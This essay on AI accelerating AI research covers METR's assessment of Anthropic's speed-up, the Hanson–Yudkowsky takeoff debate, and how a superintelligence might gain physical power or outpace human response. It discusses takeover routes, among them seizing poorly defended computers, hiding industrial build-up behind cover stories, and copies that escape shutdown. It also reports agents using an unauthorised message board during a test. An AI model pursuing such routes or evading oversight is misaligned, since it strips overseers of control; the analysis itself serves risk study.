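Measuring how fast models improve avoids relying on people's impressions. Anthropic has committed to a test of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will adopt as its models become more capable. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the test is met when two conditions hold. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from faster growth in computing or other inputs.

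In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably but not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version gave a central estimate just below a factor of 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

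Anthropic still did not consider the threshold met in September, when it published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Mowshowitz says the card gives an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

A few days later METR published the most thorough outside examination so far. Its staff had worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training, computing and unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews. Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work, but METR took no payment.

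METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. The result depends on the models and methods used.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
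| METR's alternative ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's figure in its Haiku 5.5 system card, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Either the analysis of Anthropic's models alone understates how good the earlier models were, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the earlier scores are too low, part of the apparent acceleration is measurement error.

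Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump when Mythos appeared and otherwise the same rate of progress as before. But METR also had scores for three unreleased internal models that finished training between July and October, and those scores stay on the steeper trend. Nobody outside the company could have seen this without access like METR's.

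METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and thought other factors had probably helped start it in late 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the reasoning that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted. People still run the research, and Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds it up mainly by assisting them, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

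The public can't check most of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised an analysis by Anthropic.

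The range from 1.3 to 3 is the best summary of the evidence. The company's incentives don't clearly push the figure in one direction. It was preparing to sell shares, and investors may like fast progress, but crossing its own threshold would bring demands for tighter security and closer monitoring. The larger weakness is that the index uses well-specified, easily checked tasks, where AI-run research should show its gains first. METR warned that the index could exaggerate the real improvement for this reason, and that the pace between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It also warned that further automation may already be speeding up research more than the index shows.

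### How much help a doubled pace requires

Doubling the rate of overall progress requires a larger speedup in algorithmic progress if computing keeps growing at the same rate. Researchers often express progress as growth in "effective compute", which is the computing used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training computing has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so effective compute has grown about twelvefold a year at the lower figure for computing. The Epoch index rises roughly in line with the logarithm of effective compute, so for the index to rise twice as fast, effective compute has to grow 144-fold (12 × 12) a year. If training computing still grows only fourfold, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 36-fold a year, which is a little over three times its old rate of growth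 on a logarithmic scale.

These estimates describe the whole field, and Anthropic's own numbers may differ. Cotra used similar reasoning to estimate that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to account for AI's part in the doubling. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Cotra then asked how much faster the researchers must work. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, and computing does not speed up, labour must rise by the square of the desired gain, so a twofold to threefold improvement requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI must provide more and more help to maintain the new pace. She roughly estimates that the labour gain required today is tenfold.

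That is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported, as Cotra notes. The agreement deserves only a little weight, because equally reasonable assumptions could have given her four or well over ten and, for the reasons METR gave, the poll is weak evidence. But if she is even roughly right, AI assistance already has a very large effect on the people at one company, and most of that effect does not carry over to the overall pace of progress.

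### From a faster pace to a runaway

Cotra added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but METR's measurements don't establish that it compounds. 80,000 Hours describes the trend line in the scores as suddenly becoming about twice as steep around October 2025. A single lasting speed-up would produce a bend like this followed by a steady climb, while compounding would keep making the line steeper. One year of scores from a modest number of models is not enough to distinguish the two, especially when the estimate of the new slope ranges from 1.5 to 2.8 times the old one.

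In September, before the METR assessment, Cunningham, who works at METR, and colleagues published a paper that tried to measure the strength of the loop directly. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies the three numbers described earlier: the return to research, the response of research effort to better AI and the response of AI to better algorithms. The researchers set the return to research at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They calculated from the relation between computing and the Epoch index that one more point on the index takes roughly 15 per cent more algorithmic efficiency. One more point therefore has to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent for the loop to sustain an acceleration.

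Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has actually raised productivity by about 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found any benefit from AI in engineering. If AI then raised productivity fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's researchers reported, each point added about 9 per cent. Reaching the threshold of 15 per cent a point would have required a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and they expect each further point to add more.

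The later polls show how quickly the answer could change. At the threshold rate of 15 per cent a point, research effort doubles in about five points. Staff reported twice the gain from the newest internal model that they had reported from Mythos 5. If that doubled research effort, and the newer model scores less than five points higher, the loop would be above the threshold. But doubling labour does not double research effort if experiments also need computing. If labour and computing are equally important, effort rises by only about 40 per cent, and the newer model would have to score within about two and a half points of Mythos 5 for the loop to be above the threshold. The polls are too unreliable for this calculation to establish whether it is.

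A loop below the threshold can still double the pace of progress. Suppose that each 1 per cent of improvement from outside sources, such as more staff and computers, leads through better AI to another 0.6 per cent (9 per cent divided by the threshold of 15). That 0.6 per cent leads to a further 0.36 per cent, and so on, for a total of 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5 per cent. If the outside inputs keep growing as before, algorithms eventually improve two and a half times as fast as they would without the loop, and then accelerate no further. This simplified sum ignores delays, but it shows why a doubled pace is not evidence that progress has become self-sustaining. METR ruled out a faster increase in training computing as the cause of the speed-up, but computing kept increasing throughout.

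These speeds are also far below those in the early hard-takeoff literature. At 1.9 times the old pace, ten years of progress takes a little over five years. Fitting it into a month would require 120 times the old pace. METR found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. It had little confidence in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

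A rising share of automated work can't show whether the feedback loop compounds, because even full automation can run into diminishing returns or a shortage of computers. Stronger evidence would be equal improvements arriving at shorter and shorter intervals while the number of researchers and computers stays the same. The improvements would also have to appear outside coding, mathematics and other work that is easy to check. For a hard takeoff in the 2001 sense, the intervals would have to fall to days or less.

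No AI company is likely to freeze its computing power for a year to find out, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest smaller experiments. A laboratory could randomly assign some teams more researchers and others more computing power, then compare their progress. It could save money by adding AI workers instead of people. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would help almost as much as doubling both, a large supply of AI researchers could speed up progress before new computers arrive. If it would achieve almost nothing, the loop can run only as fast as the company can add computing power.

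## How one system could gain power over the physical world

An AI that improved itself very quickly would at first be only excellent software. For the extinction argument to hold, the AI would have to get far ahead of every rival and then gain the ability to build and run machines and take raw materials. The argument works equally well with a group of AI systems that have compatible goals. Fast progress doesn't guarantee the lead or the physical power, and an AI could have one without the other.

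### UberTool and the computer mouse

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated, mostly in blog posts, whether one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. The posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), where "foom" means a sudden explosion of ability in one place.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. It plans to develop a set of tools that improve one another, to keep the improvements secret, and to enter the market only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson accepted that tools sometimes improve one another in a burst. But these bursts usually end quickly, and he counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy for long. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success.

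Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier than almost anyone, and he had a skilled team and a plan for self-improvement. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much, because he thought good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

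Yudkowsky replied that most of Engelbart's loop ran through other people. If a team creates only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, making the team 50 per cent more productive speeds up its progress by half a per cent. The mouse made people slightly better at using computers, but it didn't improve the brains that had to invent the next tool. Had each click raised Engelbart's IQ by a point, Yudkowsky wrote, "we would have had a situation on our hands". A self-improving AI improves the same system that does the inventing, and most of the loop could run inside one project.

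The reply is good, but it makes the outcome depend on how much of the loop a project carries out itself. An AI company that writes its own algorithms but buys its chips and electricity can speed up only its work on algorithms.

### What lets a leader pull away

Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The gap widens if quality depends on a few crucial choices, if resources are unequal, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It narrows if competitors buy from one another, share standards or learn one another's secrets. The form of life we descend from seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, whereas the first farmers and the first industrialists gained a much smaller advantage over their rivals. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information, which leaks between people far more easily than it did between early organisms.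 Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added to it, but he expected AI to resemble the case of early life.

Yudkowsky's best historical example was the human brain. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of their genetic material and diverged only a few million years ago, yet humans now dominate the planet. He guessed that the cause was a cascade, in which each step made the next more likely. Getting better at modelling other minds may have led to language, language to politics, and politics to stronger selection for outwitting people. Natural selection could therefore produce a huge difference in ability without working any faster than before.

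Hanson answered that chimpanzees had no way to copy the improvement. Useful genes hardly ever cross from one species to another, so better brains could spread only if humans spread. Within their own species, humans have also spread innovations by imitation and communication, which has limited the gains of whoever came first. He asked what would stop one AI's discoveries from reaching the others in the same way.

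Yudkowsky thought differences in design would stop AIs from trading improvements with one another. If two AIs each see an apple for the first time and build new ideas around it, they in effect think in different languages, even if both run the same program. The barrier would be far higher between programs with different architectures. He pointed out that AI programmers in 2008 had no standard database of concepts to plug into a new system. Even if AIs did trade improvements, people could not install a better algorithm in their own brains.

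Hanson expected standards to emerge, as they had in other industries. New technologies begin in a confusing variety of forms and then converge. Inventors who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share their work. He thought an AI would need an enormous amount of content as well as a good design, and he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematics.

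They also disagreed about how much a single insight can do. Yudkowsky's example was calculus, which makes a whole class of problems easier to solve. A project with a similar insight about intelligence might leap ahead of everyone who lacked it. Hanson agreed that such insights exist but thought they were rare, with many narrow ones for every broad one. In a later post that Tomasik quotes, he wrote that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference.

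An AI could also pull ahead by using idle computers. Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned improvements to itself. It then gets far more computing power by renting it or taking over poorly defended machines. If ten thousand times the computing power made the AI's self-improvement only ten times faster, the fifty years would shrink to five. Later improvements would also apply to all the new machines, so the pace could keep rising. For comparison, he noted that our ancestors' brains took about five million years to grow fivefold.

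Only an AI that starts small can make this jump. In 2026, the leading developers already train their models on some of the world's largest computer clusters, and those models have no idle machines with ten thousand times more capacity to move into. A new algorithm that needed far less computing could make the jump possible again.

Hanson asked why an AI with a lead would go to war when it could trade. Yudkowsky answered with an invented example in which an AI indifferent to people gains 10 units of value from sharing technology and trading, or 1,000 from taking over the universe. The example assumes that the takeover would succeed. If the chance of success were 1 per cent and failure were worth nothing, an attempt would have an expected value of 10 units, the same as trade.

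Yudkowsky also thought that competition among AIs might not save people. If several AIs kept pace with one another and traded, they could agree on a compromise and use up the living world without regard for anyone outside the agreement. A balance of power among AIs therefore protects people only if at least one of the powerful parties cares about them or still needs them.

### How a short lead becomes a long one

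Computers help engineers design better computers, yet nobody took over the world with them. Yudkowsky attributed this to the supply chain. A clever idea for a faster chip is worth little until someone builds the factory, and by then competitors have heard of it. He expected races to become less stable as competitors brought more of their supply chains and research in-house.

He illustrated the point with emulations, which are working copies of human brains run on computers. In his scenario, a state gets emulations to do useful research one day before its rivals do. If they think ten thousand times faster than people, they can do about 27 years of research in that day. Hanson thought a smooth transition was possible, but conceded that one group could gain enormous wealth if it suddenly made the last key breakthrough when the computers to run emulations already cost far less than human wages.

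By the same arithmetic, the leader in any fast takeoff can gain a very large advantage even if its rivals improve just as quickly. Suppose a rival stays six months behind the leader. At the ordinary pace of progress, it lacks six months' worth of improvements. If both double their pace, it lacks a year's worth. If both fit ten years of progress into a month, a rival only one week behind lacks more than two years' worth. In a takeoff that lasts several years, a lead of a few weeks gives the leader little advantage.

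### The case for a soft takeoff

Tomasik leaned towards Yudkowsky's view until early 2014, when a friend pointed out how severely computing power limits human-level minds. His example is AIXI, a mathematical design for an optimal general intelligence that would take an astronomical amount of computing to run. A perfect algorithm is of little use without the hardware or a long series of practical shortcuts. Tomasik also found in his own work that training data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Data and hardware tend to grow steadily, so he expected AI to improve in small steps and spread through society.

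He also draws on Anders Sandberg's observation that as knowledge grows, a project needs specialists in more fields, so a small group can't get far ahead in all of them. He cites J. Storrs Hall's argument that an AI trying to grow into a world power by itself would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people, with all their natural resources and capital. Hall argued that it would do better to specialise and sell its services, as ambitious people do.

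Copying weakens Sandberg's argument, because an AI that can learn one specialty can run a thousand copies of itself and teach each a different specialty. It weakens Hall's argument less, because the copies still need computers, electricity and equipment, and other people own nearly all of these.

Tomasik thought a soft takeoff could still be dangerous. A human-level AI that could spread copies of itself, he argued, might take control of human infrastructure without an intelligence explosion. He also did not expect a balance of power among many AIs to last. Unlike a king, who has to worry about rebellious servants, a computer can reprogram its servants to want to obey, so concentrated power would likely stay concentrated. In his view, a soft takeoff would delay the emergence of a single dominant power and give people more influence over what it would be like.

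Tomasik also points out that the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 and did not destroy the Soviet Union. How a party uses a decisive lead depends on its goals.

### The race in 2026

The AI industry has not developed quite as either Yudkowsky or Hanson expected, but in 2026 information leaks between AI projects much as Hanson said it would. Most leading developers use variants of one architecture, the transformer, and train on much of the same public text. Programmers routinely start from a model that someone else has trained, which is close to the trade in ready-made knowledge that Yudkowsky thought so difficult. Several companies also publish their models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, so anyone with enough computers can run and adapt those models.

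Yudkowsky's view of generality has held up better than Hanson's. He doubted that anyone could build a machine with humanlike skill at a job such as biology research unless it could also learn many other jobs. Today's leading systems are broad models that write software, answer medical questions and translate, whereas he had understood Hanson to expect a large number of specialized systems. The evidence on whether AI needs a lot of content partly supports both men. Developers got impressive abilities by training a fairly simple architecture on huge amounts of raw text, but that text is a large part of the human inheritance that Hanson said an AI would have to absorb.

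Open models limit how long a lead can last only if they keep up with the leaders' unreleased models. Comparing them with commercial models can understate the gap, since Anthropic had finished models that it had not released. But METR left open whether Anthropic is pulling away or only appears to be. Anthropic kept the causes of its speed-up private partly because they would help others go faster, which they could do only if others were able to copy them.

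Suppose one company did progress at twice the pace of its rivals. If it started six months ahead, after two years it would be two and a half years ahead, measured at the rivals' pace. That lead would give it a commanding position in business and perhaps in war, but it would take two years to build, and in that time competitors could hire its staff, copy its methods or ask a government to intervene. The early literature, by contrast, imagined a project that nobody noticed until it was too late.

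### Why early writers assumed nanotechnology

A superintelligence that had overtaken every rival would still depend on people to mine ore, run power stations and deliver parts. Molecular nanotechnology seemed to remove that dependence. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed machines that would build objects atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Yudkowsky wrote that, to a machine that works with atoms, the whole environment is a supply of perfect spare parts, and that such a machine can also power itself if it can make solar cells. He cited a calculation by Robert Freitas that some kinds of replicating machine could spread through the Earth in two days.

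In another 2008 work, an essay on AI as a global risk, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI would seek "rapid infrastructure", meaning any technology that lets it act on the physical world at a speed closer to that of its own thinking than to that of human industry. His main example was molecular nanotechnology. The AI would need slow human services only until it had built its first fast tools. It could then make everything else itself, without robot armies or economic pressure.

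He was more cautious about nanotechnology than this suggests. In the debate with Hanson, he said that replicators alone would not let anyone rule the world, because a government or an AI would also need designs for everything it wanted them to build. Self-replication could also arrive in stages. A machine might make 50, 90 or 99 per cent of its own parts and still need one expensive computer chip from outside. If several countries went through these stages together, none of them would necessarily gain a sudden monopoly.

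Yudkowsky also thought Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* was too optimistic in assuming that any component that fails does so immediately and visibly, without harming anything else. Engineers spend much of their time on faults that stay hidden and spread. Even in software, where they control every bit, getting a program to work as intended takes enormous effort.

According to Bayesian Investor's *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* (2022), Drexler predicted in 1986 that molecular assemblers, roughly fast 3-D printers with atomic precision, would exist within thirty years. Ten years after that deadline, nobody has built one. Living cells are tiny machines that copy themselves from materials around them, so the general idea breaks no law of physics. The delay could mean that assemblers of Drexler's kind are much harder to build than he thought, or that human engineers have lacked the time and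 interest to design them. We can't tell which from the missed deadline alone, but a superintelligence would help far more with the second problem than the first.

### Hanson's objection from manufacturing

Hanson's *Dreams of Autarky* (1999) criticised this picture nine years before the debate. "Autarky" means self-sufficiency, and Hanson thought futurists habitually expected too much of it. People grew rich through a worldwide division of labour in which everyone depends on distant strangers. Colonies under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier to make self-sufficient than colonies in space, yet hardly anybody wants to build them. A factory that made everything from raw atoms would have to automate quality control, waste disposal and recovery from errors, which Hanson said would take far better AI than existed.

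In 2008 he added an economic argument. When a plant processes bulk materials, its output tends to grow with the volume of the equipment and its cost with the surface area. A plant with eight times the output then costs only about four times as much, which halves the cost per unit. Small local plants have other advantages, such as faster delivery and more variety, but no general law favours production in a small box in a laboratory. Manufacturers also rely on skilled people, and often don't fully know how they achieve their quality.

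Hanson concluded from this that the more widely production is spread, the harder it is for an AI to build what it needs unnoticed. Yudkowsky replied that an AI with good social skills could invent cover stories and pay people to help. Hanson said this assumed extreme intelligence, because a week-old machine that had done nothing visible except order a few supplies would have to be capable of turning them into an industry stronger than the rest of the world's combined.

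The objection is strong against a secret takeover within days. It is weaker once AI systems run much of the economy, because automated mines, refineries and factories could then supply one another without people, even if none of them were self-sufficient in Hanson's sense.

### Robots, factories and doubling times

Without nanotechnology, an AI would have to expand through ordinary machinery, with robots building more robots and the factories that make them. The speed of this expansion depends on its doubling time, which is how long the whole system takes to build another of the same size.

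| Doubling time | Thousandfold growth (10 doublings) | Millionfold growth (20 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years (an economy growing at 3 per cent a year) | 230 years | 460 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1 month | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1 week | 10 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 1 day | 10 days | 20 days |

A doubling time of one year would be extremely fast by historical standards, but at that rate an AI that began with a thousandth of the world's industrial capacity would still take a decade to match today's total. Only the bottom rows of the table fit the early hard-takeoff stories, and they describe something like Freitas's replicators, which are unlike any industry operating today. Limits on sunlight and waste heat would eventually end the growth in every row.

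The doubling time has to cover the whole system. A factory might turn out its own weight in robots every month, but the system can't keep doubling monthly if each new chip plant takes three years to build. Yudkowsky's example of the missing 1 per cent shows why. If each robot needs one chip from outside, and the supply of those chips grows by 20 per cent a year, robot production can't grow faster than that for long, and at that rate it takes almost four years to double. An AI could redesign the robots to use simpler chips, or take chips from other products, but making the other parts more quickly wouldn't solve the problem.

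Without nanotechnology, the scenario is therefore slower, and the AI needs people for longer. If it killed power-station workers before it had replaced them, it would soon lose its electricity. For years, its best way to gain power might be to earn money, manage companies and make itself useful, which is close to what Hall recommended. People would have more chances to notice a bad goal, but also more reasons to keep the machine running.

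An AI doesn't need a robot body to gain power over the physical world. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats intelligence as only one of several things that make a system powerful. The system also needs resources, such as computing, money, tools and human help, and it gains influence from the authority people delegate to it and from coordination with other systems. A program that only produces text can have large effects if people or other software act on that text, but even a brilliant program can do very little if it isn't connected to anything and nobody follows its advice.

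### Experiments take time

Experiments, like factories, are a physical bottleneck. An AI trying to make a new material or a new kind of machine has to find out what works, and some of the relevant facts may not be in any book. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that this makes a fast takeoff through physical invention implausible. Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, breaks the fast scenario into four steps. A superintelligence must exist, have or quickly gain the knowledge it needs, quickly turn that knowledge into control, and then misuse that control. If the knowledge depends on slow experiments, the scenario fails at the second step.

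Luuk tested the idea with a simulated researcher that picks hypotheses and tries them out. Its intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β it picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses would lead to progress, the chance of picking a good one is

β + (1 − β) × r

If a tenth of the hypotheses are good, an ordinary researcher with β = 0.1 has a chance of 0.19 and a superintelligent one with β = 0.9 has a chance of 0.91, so the superintelligent researcher makes progress almost five times as fast. As good hypotheses become rarer, this advantage approaches but never exceeds nine times, the ratio of the two values of β.

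In the simulations, each physical test took 100 times as long as a digital one. Even a perfect chooser with β = 1 needed 902 units of time to finish in the physical case, compared with 9.4 in the digital case. Adding steps that required outside permission also reduced the advantage of intelligence. In the digital case, the superintelligent researcher went from being 8.6 times as fast as the ordinary one to 2.8 times as fast. The superintelligent researcher wastes little time on bad ideas, so waiting for approval takes up a larger share of its total time.

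The ceiling follows from Luuk's assumptions that intelligence affects only which hypothesis the researcher tests next and that each test takes a fixed time. A real superintelligence might design experiments that settle many questions at once, run thousands of them side by side, or extract answers from existing data. The time units also don't correspond to days or years, so we can't use the model to estimate how long an invention would take. The model does support the narrower point that choosing better experiments doesn't make concrete set or cells grow any faster.

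Luuk accepts two ways around the bottleneck. An AI might gain decisive power by purely digital means, where it can test ideas very quickly. Or a sufficiently dangerous physical system might already exist, with only minimal authorisation checks to keep the AI from using it. Neither route requires new physical technology, so the failure of Drexler's forecast doesn't rule out either one.

But an AI that could seize or disable existing systems might still need the people who maintain them. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how electricity supports communications, communications support logistics, and logistics sustain food supplies, medicine and production, so damage to one can spread to the rest. An AI's computers are part of the same network. An AI that brought down the network to remove human opposition could disable itself too, unless it had already secured its own power, spare parts and repair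 crews.

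## Why people might not be able to respond in time

An AI that has to wait for factories and experiments gives people more chances to notice a bad goal. They still have to find out what the AI is doing, agree on a response and carry it out in time. Writers on the hard takeoff have given three reasons to expect people to be too slow. A machine might think much faster than people do, it might copy itself and share what it learns, and its first serious failure might leave nobody able to try again.

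### Speed of thought

Vinge imagined a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers. A machine with that advantage would do a year's worth of thinking in about 31 seconds. Even with a much smaller advantage, it would make human procedures slow by comparison.

| Speed compared with a person | Calendar time for one subjective year | Subjective time in one human week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 36.5 days | 10 weeks |
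| 100 times | 3.7 days | about 2 years |
| 10,000 times | 53 minutes | about 190 years |
| 1,000,000 times | about 31 seconds | about 19,000 years |

If a company's board needs a week to meet and vote on shutting down a system that thinks a hundred times faster than the directors, the system has the equivalent of about two years to prepare.

The estimate that an AI could think a million times faster than a person usually comes from comparing the speeds of transistors and neurons. But a large AI model needs an enormous number of operations to produce one word, so the speed of its transistors is a poor guide to how fast it thinks. Its speed advantage is greatest in planning, writing software and dealing with other computers, where it rarely has to wait for a delivery or a laboratory result.

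In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect defence to keep pace with attack in computer security because defenders can use fast machines too, though human procedures may still slow defence down. They are less hopeful about biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to each person.

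### Copies that share what they learn

It takes decades to raise and educate a human expert. Once a company has trained an expert AI, it can run as many copies as its computers allow, and each copy starts with everything the original has learned.

Chan and colleagues estimate how large such a workforce could be. OpenAI's computers can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. The calculation assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power than today's models, and it leaves none for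 customers.

The number of AIs could also grow quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the AI "population" is growing about 25-fold a year. Companies have been increasing the computing power they use to run models about 2.5-fold a year, and each unit does about ten times as much work as it did the year before. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year.

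Running many copies of an AI has a different advantage from running one AI faster. A hundred copies can read a hundred reports at once, but if every step of a plan depends on the result of the last one, 99 of them have nothing to do. A single mind that thinks a hundred times faster can still think through each step faster. So twenty million AI researchers would not make research twenty million times faster.

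AIs can exchange ideas more easily than Yudkowsky expected. He thought they would struggle because each would form its own concepts, but copies of a trained model begin with the same concepts, and today's models can also write to one another in ordinary language. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) describes a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents were supposed to work in isolation. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Going through these at ten seconds each would take a person 194 hours, or almost five working weeks.

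Copying also makes an AI harder to correct. Shutting down one copy leaves the others running, and every copy has the original's flaws. A company can copy a repaired model just as easily, or run thousands of copies of an AI that monitors the rest, but it has to be able to trust the monitors. Chan and colleagues say that using AI to oversee AI reliably is an unsolved problem and that recent models have become harder to oversee.

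### Only one attempt

Engineers normally learn from failure. When an aircraft crashes, investigators study the wreckage and the manufacturer changes the design. If an AI with a bad goal became powerful enough to stop people from correcting it, they would no longer be able to change the next design.

This premise requires that designers learn too little from earlier, survivable failures to prevent a catastrophic one. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* gives a reason this might happen, which is that some safeguards work only because the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false. They may work very well for a while and then fail completely when the AI outgrows them. If a weak AI obeys because it has no means of escape, we can't infer from its obedience what it would do with one.

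He put the premise into a table, simplified below, that contrasts what a cautious forecaster assumes about AI with what a cautious designer should assume.

| | Cautious forecast | Cautious design |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Slow, with human help or work in the outside world | Rapid and self-directed |
| Ability needed to start it | Close to human level | No general intelligence |
| Takeoff | Months or years to get beyond human level | Weeks or hours to superintelligence |
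| Changes the AI's friendliness must survive | Minor changes in intelligence and outlook | Drastic ones |
| Power over the world | The AI has to cooperate with people to succeed | The AI has its own nanotechnology, and no balance of power restrains it |
| When something goes wrong | Someone can pull the plug on the first version | The first version must get through without one unrecoverable error |

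He uses the same reasoning in his comparison with a bridge. A bridge built for tanks can also carry a minivan, but one built for minivans may not hold a tank. Likewise, an AI that stays friendly when it controls nanotechnology would probably be safe in charge of traffic lights.

Yudkowsky also thought designers should choose which scenarios to prepare for by their stakes as well as their probability. A failed traffic system endangers a few million people, while an AI with nanotechnology could affect billions. If stakes are simply multiplied by probability, a 0.1 per cent chance of the second deserves as much weight as the certainty of the first, though he did not fully accept arithmetic of this kind.

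The last row of the table does not require a perfect design. Yudkowsky considered programming errors almost certain, and in a second table he told designers to assume that the programmers had made fundamental philosophical mistakes. He wanted an AI that was able and motivated to learn what friendliness requires, so that it could correct mistakes in what its programmers had taught it. The most dangerous error would be one that removed this motivation.

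A design assumption like this doesn't need to be probable, so the table isn't evidence that a hard takeoff will happen. Yudkowsky believed on separate grounds that it was also the most likely case. He had already described such a takeoff in a mailing-list post, *Re: Singularity?* (1999). Another member had written that travelling into the Singularity meant crossing "a sea of turmoil", and Yudkowsky disagreed. He wrote that, given a worldwide computer network, some seed AI code and a poorly secured nanotechnology laboratory, everything would be over "before anyone has time to panic", then added, "Or at least that's the idea." He was offering the speed as a reason to expect less turmoil, and he wrote the post before he began to worry that a superintelligence might not be benevolent.

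He recognised that designers can make their assumptions so demanding that the problem becomes impossible. The most cautious assumption for a designer may also be reckless for someone else. A government that is certain a takeoff will last only hours has little reason to set up incident reporting or negotiate a treaty, since neither would help in time. If the takeoff then lasts three years, the government will have given up the measures that could have helped most.

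### Decisions at ten times the speed

More recent writers mostly worry about a takeoff of months or years. In IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, the futurist Anders Sandberg recalls a workshop where some participants were confident that self-improvement would happen faster than society could adapt.

Chan and colleagues calculate how soon AI progress might become ten times faster if AI took over all AI research. They average estimates from three areas of the field to get a returns parameter of about 1.4, and assume software efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes around five weeks.

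This calculation is fragile. It leaves out shortages of computing power and data. In two of the three areas, the plausible range for the returns parameter also includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down. The averages imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though they would probably duplicate some work. If doubling the researchers only doubled the pace, the same returns parameter would give about 23 months.

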